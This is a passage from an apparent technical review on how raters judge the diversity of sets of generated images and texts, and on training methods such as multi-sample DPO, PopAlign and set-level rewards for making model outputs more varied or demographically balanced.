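For the main study, Albuquerque and colleagues used sets of eight with the counting question. A language model suggested everyday concepts and an attribute for each, such as apple and colour or chair and style. The researchers removed ambiguous ones, leaving 86 pairs. The five generators were Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5, Muse 2.2, DALL-E 3 and Flux 1.1.

Each generator made 20 pictures per prompt, which the researchers combined at random into ten sets of eight. Two of these sets share 3.2 pictures on average, so ten comparisons contain less information than they would with ten sets of newly generated pictures. A rare mode can also be missing from all ten sets. If a generator draws a green apple 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that none of its 20 pictures, and therefore none of the sets, includes one.

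Five raters judged each comparison, taking 32 seconds on average. Twenty people supplied all 24,591 annotations, including those from the pilot tests, which is about 219 hours of work at that speed. Ten comparisons for every combination of the 86 prompts and ten generator pairs, with five raters each, would have produced 43,000 annotations, so some comparisons must have been missing or had fewer raters. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed only three to five seconds to compare a pair of video clips, although that was a different task.

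To rank the generators, the researchers took the raters' most common answer for each comparison, then combined the comparisons for each concept into a single result. They used a binomial test to check whether one generator won significantly more than half of the concepts. Combining the results by concept is sensible because it avoids treating overlapping sets as independent evidence, but it discards the size of each win. A generator that shows one more colour than its rival gets the same credit as one that shows seven more.

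No other generator was significantly more diverse than Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1. The result depends on having enough prompts. Reducing the 86 concepts to 74 changed none of the conclusions, but with only 24, the annotations no longer showed a significant difference between Imagen 3 and Imagen 2.5.

### What high agreement means

Albuquerque and colleagues measured agreement among raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

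α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Alpha was above 0.8 for every pair of generators. People who follow these instructions therefore usually reach the same answer, so a ranking depends less on who did the rating. When agreement is this high, a fifth rater probably adds less information than a new prompt would.

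Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, though. All the raters agreed that the set of chairs had far fewer than eight kinds. Whether they were right depends on whether the prompts or the pictures define the correct answer. Raters can also share a gap in knowledge. On the golden set, the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate than the human raters. The model and the raters differed mainly on architectural styles, which people from different backgrounds may not know equally well.

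The instructions also made agreement easier, because they told raters to count the values and base their answers on the counts. The final answers followed the counts closely, with a correlation of 0.88. An alpha above 0.8 therefore means that people count colours in much the same way. It doesn't measure whether they want apples in eight colours, and they might disagree strongly about that.

### Choosing a set to work with

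In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024) asked raters to imagine that they and their coworkers needed a picture for a presentation and that two designers had each sketched eight possibilities. Raters chose which designer's sketches they would rather show to the group, on a five-point scale with "the same" in the middle. The question did not use the word "diverse", but variety is clearly useful to a group that is still looking for ideas.

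The study compared three image generators on 1,500 prompts, drawn equally from short photo captions, long photo descriptions and requests typed by real users. Three raters judged each comparison, giving 13,500 annotations. Each annotation took 106 seconds on average, more than three times as long as in the DeepMind study, and cost about $0.50, or about $6,750 in total.

Agreement was lower than in the DeepMind study. Arabzadeh and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they counted only which set a rater preferred, not by how much, kappa was 0.62 for the long descriptions, 0.56 for the short captions and 0.41 for the users' own requests. The two studies' coefficients aren't directly comparable, but one would expect a lower value here because each rater has to decide how much relevance, quality and variety matter.

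Relevance seems to have mattered most. When the prompts were short captions, the two strongest generators both did well, and raters called their sets the same in 26% of cases. For the users' requests, that share fell to 12%, which the researchers attribute to one generator being more likely to fail at a difficult prompt. A simple score for how much the pictures in a set differed did not agree significantly with the raters' choices.

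Variety may still have helped among relevant pictures, but this protocol can't separate its effect from that of relevance. Training a generator on these preferences would reward sets that people find useful, and the generator might well become better at following prompts without becoming more varied.

### Which differences between people count

Naming the relevant attribute is harder for people than for apples, because diversity among people involves many attributes at once. A researcher who lists only gender and skin tone has already excluded the others. *Generalized People Diversity* (Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) left more of that choice to the raters. It used image search results rather than generated images, but judging the diversity of a set is a similar task in both cases.

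Raters compared two sets of nine pictures and said which showed more social and cultural diversity among the people in them. One set contained the search engine's most relevant results, and the other came from a method designed to add diversity. Four raters judged each comparison, one from each of Brazil, India, Ghana and the Philippines. The score was the percentage of judgments in which raters called the method's set more diverse, minus the percentage in which they called it less diverse.

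The researchers tested this on two collections of search results. The first, Occupations, includes many drawings and pictures in which people are small or absent. The second, Diverse People, is mostly close-ups of people who differ in many ways.

| How the method chose pictures | Occupations | Diverse People |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.2 | +23.8 |
| By skin tone and gender expression | +31.2 | +42.1 |
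| By any visual difference | −30.5 | +55.6 |
| By learned differences between people (PATHS) | +57.9 | +53.9 |

The negative score is good evidence that raters can follow this kind of instruction. Selecting pictures for visual differences of any kind gives the Occupations sets varied backgrounds and drawing styles. If raters had been judging overall variety, they would have called those sets more diverse, but they more often called them less diverse because they were judging the people.

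But the raters gave some differences more weight than others. In each of 100 groups of three pictures, one person differed from the other two in skin tone and another differed in gender expression. When asked who was most different, raters chose the person with the different gender expression in 81 groups and the one with the different skin tone in 11. In a smaller test with 12 groups, raters in all four regions consistently picked the one woman who wore a hijab.

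The study had only eight raters, and another group might use different weights. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite psychological research which found that whether people see a group as diverse can depend on how their own identity relates to those of its members. A model trained to maximise these judgments might vary gender expression and clothing but neglect skin tone, because raters notice skin tone less.

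The study also suggests that small comparisons can't simply replace judgments of whole sets. The researchers collected odd-one-out choices for 30,000 groups of three pictures and used them to train part of PATHS. A version that relied on those choices alone scored only +8.4 and +12.0. The paper gives several possible reasons, including that there was too little data and that picking the odd one out of three is a different task from judging the diversity of nine.

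### Variation that somebody asked for

A set can vary in ways the user doesn't care about. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) showed participants pictures of a group sitting at a table with laptops and books, and asked what they would like to vary. One wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people pictured to do different things, and a third wanted to vary the ethnicity of the people pictured. No single diversity score for these pictures could suit all three participants.

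T-DIG lets users type a prompt and say in their own words what should vary. A language model turns the request into several more specific prompts, which it passes to an image generator. To build a test, the researchers collected 405 prompts with such requests from 58 people who had used the system. A different group then saw two sets of four pictures, one from T-DIG and one from a rival method, and scored each set from 1 to 10 on how much it varied in the requested way. They also scored how well each set matched the prompt.

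Raters gave T-DIG's sets average scores of 7.4 to 8.3 for the requested variation, depending on the comparison, and gave sets from ordinary repeated sampling 2.4 to 3.9. Another method, CADS, adds noise to the generator's internal representation of the prompt. Its sets were about as varied as T-DIG's by an automatic measure of overall visual difference, but raters gave them 3.9 to 5.1. Much of their variety was of a kind the user hadn't requested. The comparison is somewhat unfair because CADS has no way of receiving the request, but it shows that overall variety can differ greatly from the variety a user wants.

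By majority vote, raters found T-DIG's set more varied than its rival's in 64–96% of cases, depending on the rival and the image generator. There were 405 requests across four rivals and four generators, or only about 25 for each combination. Assuming no ties, T-DIG would win at least 64% of 25 comparisons against an equally good rival about 11% of the time by luck. The results at the high end of the range and the large gap in average scores are much less likely to be due to luck.

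A score from 1 to 10 also records more than a choice of winner, because it shows whether a set won narrowly or by a wide margin. The participants' comments include distinctions that even a score would miss. One complained that a set of yukatas (light kimonos) varied in colour but hardly in style. Another noted that the women in a set were of different races, as requested, but that two of the four pictures showed Asian women. A third got the variation they wanted, but the hair colour also changed, which contradicted the prompt.

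### Is the mix fair?

None of these four studies asked raters to judge whether a mix is fair, which is a separate question from how varied it is and whether the user wants that variety. Albuquerque and colleagues told the language model to leave out concepts that involve people, but they suggest others could use their method to measure demographic diversity.

Their counting question would suit that purpose poorly, because it measures which values appear and not how often. Seven men and one woman count as two genders, the same as four men and four women. Suppose one model draws men and women equally often, while another draws men 75% of the time. In sets of eight, both genders appear 99% of the time for the even model and 90% for the other, so counting gives a tie in 89% of comparisons. Counting would work better for the 94/6 split among the doctors, where both genders appear in only 39% of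 sets.

Raters could look at the proportions instead, but a set of eight is too small to judge a model by. A model that produces men and women equally often will still produce six or more people of the same gender in 29% of its sets, and a rater who sees one of these sets might reasonably conclude that the model is biased.

The wording of the question also determines whether the labels reveal what mix people want. In the earlier example, one rater wants women in half of the pictures of engineers and the other wants them in a tenth. Suppose both raters compare a set with four women out of eight to a set with one. If they are asked which set is more diverse, they may give the same answer, which would hide their disagreement. If they are asked which mix they would like the model to produce, the first picks the set with four women and the second picks the set with one. Set comparisons can therefore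 record a preference that comparisons of single pictures miss, but only if raters are asked which mix they want.

For a single share such as this one, it may be simpler to ask people what share they want and then check it by counting a few hundred outputs. Comparing sets is more useful when people can recognise a good mix but can't easily describe it in numbers.

### Sets of texts

There are few comparable studies of people judging sets of generated texts. The language-model studies in earlier sections mostly measured diversity with text embeddings or AI judges, and when people did compare texts, they compared individual texts rather than sets. The accuracy figures for pictures may not apply to texts, because a rater can take in eight pictures at a glance but has to read texts one after another.

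Judging sets of stories also takes longer because raters have to read them. Two sets of eight 200-word stories contain 3,200 words, which take about 13 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, compared with 32 seconds for a pair of picture sets. By the last story, a rater may have forgotten how the first one ended. Asking raters to count a named attribute, such as the number of different endings, could help with memory, as it seems to have done for pictures. Researchers could also shorten the task by giving raters a one-line summary of each story, but whoever writes the summaries then decides which differences the raters can see.

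## Training on preferences between sets of outputs

Training a model on a preference between two sets of outputs requires a loss that uses that preference. In 2024, Wang and colleagues at Meta and Li and colleagues at UCLA independently extended DPO to sets. Both groups report more varied outputs. But they constructed the preferred sets themselves instead of asking raters to choose them, and their losses score a set by summing or averaging its members' scores. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from comparing sets.

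### From a preference between sets to a loss

Wang and colleagues call their method multi-sample DPO, or mDPO. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, with sets in place of single outputs:

P(set G beats set H) = σ(r(x, G) − r(x, H))

The reward r now scores a whole set, so it could in principle score a set showing a man and a woman higher than one showing two men.

As in DPO, we can write the reward in terms of the trained model:

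r(x, G) = β log(π(G|x) / π₀(G|x)) + a constant

Here π(G|x) is the probability of drawing the whole set. The model draws each of the k outputs separately, so this probability is a product:

π(G|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x) · … · π(yₖ|x)

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which grows with the size of the set. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues use the geometric mean of the probabilities, which replaces the sum with an average. If s(y) stands for the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), the loss is

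−log σ(β · (average of s over the winning set − average of s over the losing set))

With one output per set, this is ordinary DPO.

They make the same change to Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. When the same output always wins, DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between winner and loser. IPO aims for a fixed gap c instead. The multi-sample version, mIPO, uses

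(average of s over the winning set − average of s over the losing set − c)²

where c = 1/(2τ) and τ is a setting that the developer chooses. With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5.

This loss needs a correction because small sets give noisy averages, and squaring turns the noise into an upward bias. If each set has k outputs, and the log-ratios have variance v₁ among possible winners and v₂ among possible losers, the squared error is too high by (v₁ + v₂)/k on average. When both variances are 4 and each set has five outputs, the excess is 1.6. mIPO estimates the two variances from the sets and subtracts the excess. This requires at least two outputs per set, since variance can't be estimated from one. mDPO has no comparably simple correction, so it remains biased for small sets. In a simulation with a squared loss, the biased and corrected estimates became similar as the sets grew.

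### Random numbers

For the first experiment, Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3-8B for random whole numbers within a range. They built about 3,000 pairs of sets, with evenly distributed numbers preferred over unevenly distributed ones, and trained on sets of five. They then compared the models on 100 new prompts, and the winner on each was the model whose predicted probabilities had higher entropy, meaning they were more even.

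mIPO beat IPO on 95% of the prompts, and mDPO beat DPO on 80%. These percentages count how often one model was more even than another but don't measure the difference. A model that was only slightly more even on every prompt would win 100% of the time.

The single-output methods did about as well as their multi-sample versions. Against a model trained only to imitate good answers, single-output IPO won on 98% of the prompts and single-output DPO on 99%. So pairs of single outputs can make a model's choice of numbers more even, even though 3 is no better an answer than 5. All four methods included a term for imitating the winning numbers, because without it the models tended to produce numbers outside the requested range.

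### Occupations

The image experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50 occupations, 40 for training and 10 for testing. Each winning set had six pictures, one for every combination of two genders and three races. The researchers generated these by specifying the gender and race for each picture. The losing pictures came from the original model without those instructions.

Training began with 500 steps of imitating the winning pictures, followed by 5,000 steps of either DPO or mDPO. A separate AI model classified the gender and race of the people in the test pictures. The table gives the average Simpson indices for the test occupations. The highest possible value is 0.50 for gender and 0.67 for race.

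| Model | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Imitation only | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| mDPO | 0.353 | 0.516 |

If all occupations had the same gender split, an index of 0.110 would correspond to about 94/6, and mDPO's 0.353 to about 77/23. mDPO produces the most diverse pictures, but DPO on the same data achieves 71% of mDPO's gain over the original model for gender and 82% for race, and imitation alone achieves 86% and 84%.

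These percentages include the imitation stage that DPO and mDPO share. If the imitation row shows the model at the end of that stage, DPO then lowered the gender index by 0.035 and the race index by 0.007, while mDPO raised them by 0.035 and 0.062. This contrast is the best evidence in the experiment that larger sets made a difference. But the test used only ten occupations, so a few unusual ones could have a large effect on differences of this size.

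### Stories in five genres

For stories, Wang and colleagues used Llama 3-8B to write five responses to each of more than 8,000 prompts, one each in fantasy, science fiction, mystery, romance and horror. These formed the winning set. The losing set was five stories from the older Llama 2-7B, which received the prompt without a genre. DPO and IPO used one story from each set, while the multi-sample methods used three or five.

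GPT-4o then sorted the trained models' stories into the five genres and graded their quality with 14 yes/no questions. In the table, unevenness is the KL divergence between the genre shares and an even split, so lower is better.

| Method | Stories per set | Unevenness | Quality (out of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.170 | 10.57 |
| mDPO | 3 | 0.126 | 10.67 |
| mDPO | 5 | 0.142 | 11.48 |
| IPO | 1 | 0.125 | 10.62 |
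| mIPO | 3 | 0.094 | 11.19 |
| mIPO | 5 | 0.050 | 10.81 |

The multi-sample methods spread their stories more evenly over the genres than their single-output counterparts without reducing quality, but the differences are modest. If the divergence is measured from the model's genre shares to an even split, using natural logarithms, DPO's stories have the same entropy as 4.2 equally common genres, compared with 4.8 for mIPO with sets of five. For mDPO, sets of five gave a less even spread than sets of three.

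The winners and losers came from different models, so they differed in more than genre. Training could therefore teach Llama 3 to avoid anything typical of Llama 2. The comparison also leaves out Llama 3 before DPO, so it doesn't show whether DPO made the stories more or less varied.

### Sets as a remedy for noisy labels

Wang and colleagues also tested whether training on sets improves general quality when diversity isn't the aim. They generated five answers per prompt with Llama 3-70B and five with the smaller Llama 3-8B, and always labelled the 70B answers as winners. Some of these labels must be wrong, because the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer.

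Larger sets make such errors less common. Suppose the quality of both models' answers is normally distributed with the same spread, and a single answer from the larger model is better 60% of the time. The average of five answers from that model is then better than the average of five from the smaller model 71% of the time. As expected, results generally improved with set size, although mIPO did worse with five answers than with four.

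When GPT-4o provided cleaner labels, sets of two did only slightly better than single answers, and the researchers concluded that comparing sets had no advantage without label noise. They call GPT-4o's labels noise-free, which is too strong, but the test is informative as long as those labels were more accurate than the automatic ones. In this experiment, comparing sets worked much like taking a vote among several noisy comparisons.

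Averaging over a set can't remove an error that all of a model's answers share. If every answer from a stronger 70B model has some irrelevant habit, training to prefer a set of five of them rewards the habit just as training to prefer one does. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that DPO does worse than it could when all its pairs come from one stronger and one weaker model and nobody judges the answers. Drawing the pairs from a wider range of models improved the average score of three of the four models trained this way.

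### PopAlign

Li and colleagues developed PopAlign for image generators and tested it mainly on SDXL. They used ChatGPT to write 300 prompts that didn't specify gender or race, such as one about a botanist in a forest. They then added identities such as "female" or "Asian" to these prompts and generated ten pictures for each new version. These pictures formed the winning sets. The losing sets came from 100 pictures generated for each original prompt.

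An automatic classifier checked that the pictures showed the requested identities, and the researchers discarded unclear ones, such as the many pictures of astronauts whose helmets kept the classifier from determining their gender. During training, every picture had the original prompt as its caption, so a picture made for "female botanist" served as a good answer to "botanist".

PopAlign starts from the same set-level version of DPO, but its final loss treats each picture separately. To see how, ignore the separate denoising steps and consider two sets of N pictures each. The gap between their scores is a sum over all 2N pictures, with a plus sign for the winners and a minus sign for the losers. The function log σ is concave, which means that

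log σ(average of z) ≥ average of log σ(z)

The objective for sets is therefore at least as high as an average over individual pictures of

log σ(β′ · g · (s(y) − μ))

where g is +1 for a picture from a winning set and −1 for one from a losing set. The coefficient β′ is a multiple of β, and μ is a baseline, which in practice is the average log-ratio in the current batch. Raising this average also raises a guaranteed minimum for the set objective. (The published proof prints the last inequality the wrong way round, but the bound is correct.)

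Training with this loss uses only a label for each picture, "from a winning set" or "from a losing set", much as KTO learns from separate desirable and undesirable outputs. It never compares two sets, or even two pictures, so shuffling the winning pictures for a prompt into different sets would not change the average.

Moving the baseline μ closer to the log-ratios of the losing pictures made training diverge, while moving it closer to those of the winning pictures made the generated pictures more balanced but lower in quality.

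### SDXL before and after training

Li and colleagues tested the models on 100 new prompts, with 100 pictures for each. They measured discrepancy, the distance between the model's group shares and the target shares, so lower is better. For a single prompt with a target of half men and half women, a discrepancy of 0.417 corresponds to a split of about 79/21, and 0.184 to about 63/37. The table also gives two quality scores. HPS is a version of the reward model discussed earlier, and CLIP measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

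| Model | Gender discrepancy | Race discrepancy | HPS | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.417 | 0.666 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| SDXL, imitation of winning pictures | 0.307 | 0.471 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| SDXL + PopAlign | 0.184 | 0.258 | 25.9 | 28.2 |
| SDXL-DPO | 0.294 | 0.642 | 34.6 | 31.5 |
| SDXL-DPO + PopAlign | 0.189 | 0.331 | 33.2 | 31.4 |

SDXL-DPO is a version of SDXL that other researchers had already tuned on ordinary pairwise preferences. Its gender discrepancy was lower than SDXL's and its race discrepancy was nearly the same, so preference training doesn't always make demographic imbalance worse. Raters may have preferred pictures of women, or a style that was more common in those pictures, but it isn't possible to tell which from the scores.

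PopAlign reduced both discrepancies, whether it started from SDXL or SDXL-DPO. Training SDXL to imitate the winning pictures achieved just under half of PopAlign's reduction and lowered both quality scores. This is good evidence that PopAlign makes better use of the pictures than imitation does, but it isn't evidence that comparing sets helps, because the losing pictures and the KL penalty could also explain the difference. Ordinary DPO on pairs of these same pictures would be a better baseline. SDXL-DPO isn't a substitute, because it was trained on different pictures and labels.

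A simulation with three clusters of points also shows why imitation is risky. Two clusters stood for an over-represented and an under-represented group, and the third stood for unrelated content missing from the training data. Imitation and PopAlign both balanced the two groups, but only PopAlign kept the third cluster.

The change had little effect on other prompts. When a prompt named an identity, SDXL showed it correctly 99.8% of the time before PopAlign and 98.0% afterwards. On prompts written by real users, quality scores stayed close to the original model's.

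The researchers also showed people two sets of five pictures, one set from each model. Three raters judged each pair of sets, and they generally found PopAlign's sets more diverse and fair, and about equal in quality. But the question combined "diverse" and "fair", and the instructions mentioned colour and subject matter as well as race and gender, so the answers don't show whether people preferred the new gender split, even if they could see the difference.

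The researchers also chose the target. They treated prompts that didn't mention an identity as neutral, but acknowledge that people disagree about some of them, for example about whether "the president of the United States" should sometimes produce a picture of a woman.

### An average cannot prefer a mix

Suppose raters prefer a set with two different stories, {A, B}, to both {A, A} and {B, B}. No averaged score can represent this preference. If s(A) and s(B) are the stories' scores, the sets score as follows:

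- {A, A} scores s(A)
- {B, B} scores s(B)
- {A, B} scores (s(A) + s(B))/2

The mixed set {A, B} always scores halfway between {A, A} and {B, B}, so it can't beat both. Beating {A, A} would require B to score higher than A, and beating {B, B} would require the reverse.

If {A, A} and {B, B} lose to {A, B} equally often, the best fit gives A and B equal scores. mDPO then keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model. Although the raters were certain that they wanted variety, the model learns only what it would from ties between A and B.

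The problem arises when the derivation replaces the probability of a set with the product of its outputs' probabilities. DPO's formula for the reward holds at the optimum, but a model that draws its outputs separately may be unable to reach the optimum for a reward that favours variety. Suppose the reference model produces stories A and B equally often, and a set of two earns a reward of 1 if the stories differ and 0 if they match. At β = 1, the optimal distribution over sets gives different stories 73% of the time, but two separate draws from one distribution over A and B can differ at most 50% of the time. Substituting the product therefore assumes that the set reward is a sum of rewards for single outputs.

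An averaged score can still make a lopsided model more balanced. If a model mostly draws men, raters who like mixed sets will usually be choosing {man, woman} over {man, man}, because {woman, woman} rarely appears. The best fit then gives women a higher score. This helps only while men are too common. Once the model is balanced, {man, man} and {woman, woman} lose equally often, and the scores for men and women should be equal again. A developer would therefore have to keep collecting new comparisons as the model changed.

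### Why the trained models became more varied

At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero. The expected gradient of the mDPO loss is then

−(β/2) · (average of ∇log π(y) over winners − average of ∇log π(y) over losers)

where ∇log π(y) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make output y more likely. The averages run over all possible winners and losers, and the size of the sets doesn't appear. Sets of one and sets of six therefore push the model in the same direction on average, with the same strength. Larger sets only make each step less noisy. The same is true of mIPO, where the factor β/2 becomes 2c.

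The direction depends on which outputs the researchers put into the winning and losing sets. Suppose half the winning pictures show women, and the losing pictures come from a model that produces 94% men and 6% women. If we draw one picture from each set, a woman beats a man 47% of the time and a man beats a woman 3% of the time. The other half of the pairs show people of the same gender, so the woman wins 94% of the mixed pairs. Building the sets this way has the same effect as raters judging pictures of women to be better, even though no rater made that judgment.

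Ordinary DPO can learn a balanced distribution from such pairs. The best-fitting reward for an output is the logarithm of its frequency among the winners divided by its frequency among the losers. If the losers come from the reference model, DPO's optimum at β = 1 is the winners' distribution, which is 50/50 in this example. At β = 0.5 it overshoots to 6/94. The model becomes more varied because the winning outputs are more broadly distributed, and no comparison between sets is needed.

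Set size matters later in training because comparing sets makes the labels more one-sided than comparing single pairs. Suppose each winning set has three men and three women, and each losing set is six samples from the 94/6 model. The winning set contains more women in 99.6% of comparisons, and the losing set contains more in only about 0.02%. To fit these labels, mDPO needs a reward gap between women and men about 12 times as large as with single pairs. At β = 1, its optimum would be a model that generates almost only women.

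mDPO's extra gain may therefore come from a harder push towards the under-represented group. This helps as long as training stops early enough, and the model in the occupations experiment was still short of balance on average. But the loss itself doesn't recognise balance as the goal.

mIPO has another advantage over its single-output version. To turn a 94/6 split into an even one, the model has to raise the probability of women and lower that of men, so their log-ratios must differ. Ordinary IPO penalises this difference because it tries to give every winner–loser pair the same gap. In the 94/6 example, the extra penalty for reaching 50/50 is about 2.3. mIPO's variance correction removes the penalty, which may help explain why mIPO beat IPO by more than mDPO beat DPO in the random-number test.

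One could test whether the composition of the sets matters by regrouping the same winning pictures so that half the winning sets contain only men and the other half only women. These sets would look much less varied to a person, but the expected update at the start of training would be the same. The runs with the original and regrouped sets should use the same number of pictures per step. If the model became equally balanced in both runs, the gain would have come from the overall mix of winning pictures rather than the variety within each set.

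*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) generates many answers to a prompt and separates those with high rewards from those with low rewards. It picks the most unusual high-reward answer as the winner and the most typical low-reward answer as the loser. The full set of answers therefore determines which pair is used for training, but the loss compares only the two answers in that pair, not sets.

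### Groups that improve quality

Many developers already generate several answers per prompt and discard all but two before running DPO. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested whether keeping the others improves quality. In the main experiment, a reward model scored answers from several language models. The eight highest-scoring answers formed the positive group, and the eight lowest-scoring formed the negative group. The groups were smaller for the largest model.

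One of the losses they tested, Margin, has the same basic form as mDPO. Another, All-Pairs, averages the DPO loss over every pair of a positive and a negative answer. The table gives average scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning, programming and following instructions.

| Model | DPO, one random pair | Margin | All-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 32.8 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 48.5 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
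| Olmo 3.1, 32B | 56.5 | 57.5 | 59.6 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that groups consistently outperform single pairs. This holds for the two Olmo models, but for the smallest model, groups improved the mathematics scores and not the overall average. With the 7B model, groups of eight gave most of the benefit, and groups of 16 added little. The gap between groups and pairs narrowed when DPO used the best and worst answers instead of a random pair.

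For All-Pairs, using the whole group provably leaves the expected gradient the same as for a randomly chosen pair and only reduces its variance. Better gradient estimates can improve quality, but they add no new incentive for varied answers. Under Margin, every answer in the positive group gets the same weight, so eight copies of a good answer get as much credit as eight different good answers.

Groups also require more memory, because a direct implementation has to hold the calculations for all the answers at once. Leng and colleagues avoid this by first calculating each answer's weight and then training on the answers separately. This gives the same gradient as the original group loss, because the group affects each answer's update only through its weight. *Mult-DPO* (2026) likewise uses sets of positive items to make recommendations more accurate, not more varied.

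### Rewards for the set as a whole

Rewarding variety requires a score that depends on how the members of a set relate to one another. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney et al., 2025) gives a formal test for this. An objective truly depends on sets if no fixed score for single outputs matches its expected value for every model. The average reward of a set fails the test because its expected value equals the expected reward of one output.

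Their own objective passes it:

f(set) = (average reward of the members) × (diversity of the set)

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. If stories A and B each earn a reward of 1, and diversity is 1 for different stories and 0 for identical ones, then {A, B} scores 1 while {A, A} and {B, B} score 0. An averaged score can't represent this preference for the mixed set. *Poly-EPO* (2026) applies the approach to language models, and *SetPO* (2026) instead gives each output credit for what it adds to the diversity of its group. Khanuja and colleagues used a set reward to train the models behind T-DIG. In these methods a formula or another model measures diversity, so people's choices between sets don't determine the reward.

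Another way around the problem is to have the model write the whole set as a single output. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) joins several answers into one text and applies DPO to pairs of such texts, in which the preferred text varies its wording and the rejected one repeats itself. The probability of the second answer can now depend on the first, so the model can learn to avoid repetition. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) also trains a model to produce a set in one attempt. But a model that writes varied lists won't necessarily give different answers when several users each ask for one. The first paper constructed its preferred texts, and the answers in them differ only in wording.

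Training on people's own choices between sets would require many more judgments. Li and colleagues describe a procedure in which a person starts with a set of pictures, sees one replaced at random, and accepts the change only if it makes the set fairer. This repeats until the set looks balanced. They left this for future work because of the cost. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), people compared sets of four answers for diversity, but only to check an AI evaluator's judgments.

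AI judges could supply set labels more cheaply, but they can be badly biased. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) asked a language model which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. The model chose the second set 87% of the time, even though the order was random. The paper therefore used GPT-4o to rate each set five times on a five-point scale and compared the average ratings.

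## Training on rewards computed over many outputs

A program can measure the variety of a model's outputs by counting categories, comparing the features of pictures or checking how similar texts are, so people don't have to compare sets. But training algorithms make individual outputs more or less likely, so a developer training on such a score has to decide how much credit each output deserves. The usual method is to credit each output by how much the score would change if the model produced it slightly more often.

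### From a score to a reward

Suppose a model's category shares are p₁, p₂, …, pₖ, and a small fraction ε of its total probability moves to category c, taken from all categories in proportion to their shares. The Simpson index then changes by about

ε · (−2p_c + 2(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²))

The second term is the same for every category, and training depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the term has no effect. Dropping it leaves a reward of −2p_c, or minus twice the category's current share. With the 94/6 split, a picture of a man gets a reward of −1.88 and a picture of a woman gets −0.12.

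An earlier section showed that averaging a fixed score for single outputs can't reproduce the Simpson index. That result doesn't apply to these rewards because they change with the mix of outputs. At a 50/50 split, pictures of women and pictures of men both earn −1, so training favors neither. If 60% of the pictures showed women, those pictures would earn −1.20 and pictures of men would earn −0.80, so training would favor pictures of men. An ordinary reward model can't adjust like this because it scores each output on its own.

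A developer who calculated the rewards once and froze them would badly overshoot an even split. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal model under the frozen rewards draws a man about once in 2.8 million pictures. If the developer keeps updating the rewards, the model settles at about 56% men and 44% women. It doesn't reach an even split because the penalty still pulls it towards 94% men.

The same method works for other scores. For entropy, an output's reward is minus the logarithm of its probability, which is how the entropy bonus in Soft Preference Learning acts on individual texts. If the developer has target shares t, one possible score is minus the sum of the squared gaps between p and t, which gives an output in category c a reward of −2(p_c − t_c). Under the target of the rater who wants women in half of the pictures of engineers, a picture of a woman currently gets +0.88 and a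 picture of a man −0.88. Under the target of the rater who wants women in a tenth of them, the rewards are +0.08 and −0.08. The computed rewards distinguish these two raters, which pairwise labels could not do, but only because somebody has already supplied the target.

The current shares also have to be estimated from a sample. A group of sixteen pictures from the 94/6 model includes no women 37% of the time. Every picture in such a group gets the same reward, so the group provides no training signal about gender. Pooling the counts with earlier batches gives a better estimate, but training still can't reward a kind of picture the model never draws.

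### Matching the statistics of real photographs

Few picture collections have a list of categories that covers everything a developer might want to vary. Three image papers from 2026 instead use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones. A neural network called Inception turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, or features. FID then compares the means and covariances of these features in the two collections. For a single feature, the formula is

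FID = (μ_g − μ_r)² + (σ_g − σ_r)²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, g stands for generated pictures and r for real ones. A lower FID is better. A generator that draws too narrow a range of pictures has too small a σ_g, which raises its FID, but so do blurred or distorted pictures.

Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, derive the first-order reward for FID, which they call FIDgrad. For one feature, if u is the difference between a picture's value and the generated mean, the reward is

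−2(μ_g − μ_r)u − (1 − σ_r/σ_g)u² + a constant

The first term rewards pictures that bring the generated mean closer to the real one, and the second corrects the spread. Suppose the means already match. If the generated pictures vary half as much as the real ones, the reward is u² plus a constant, so unusual pictures get the highest reward. If they vary twice as much, the reward is −u²/2 plus a constant, so typical pictures get the highest reward. The same picture's reward can therefore rise or fall as the model changes.

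Erbach and colleagues left the image generator, MAR-B, unchanged and trained a separate network to choose the order in which the generator fills in the patches of a picture. They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in which the prompt is a class such as "lion". FID fell from 4.09 with a random order to 2.78 with the learned one. They also measured the distance in five other feature spaces that the reward did not use, and this score fell only from 13.69 to 13.28. Percentage changes on the two scales may not be comparable, but a drop of 32% on one and 3% on the other suggests that much of the gain was specific to Inception's features.

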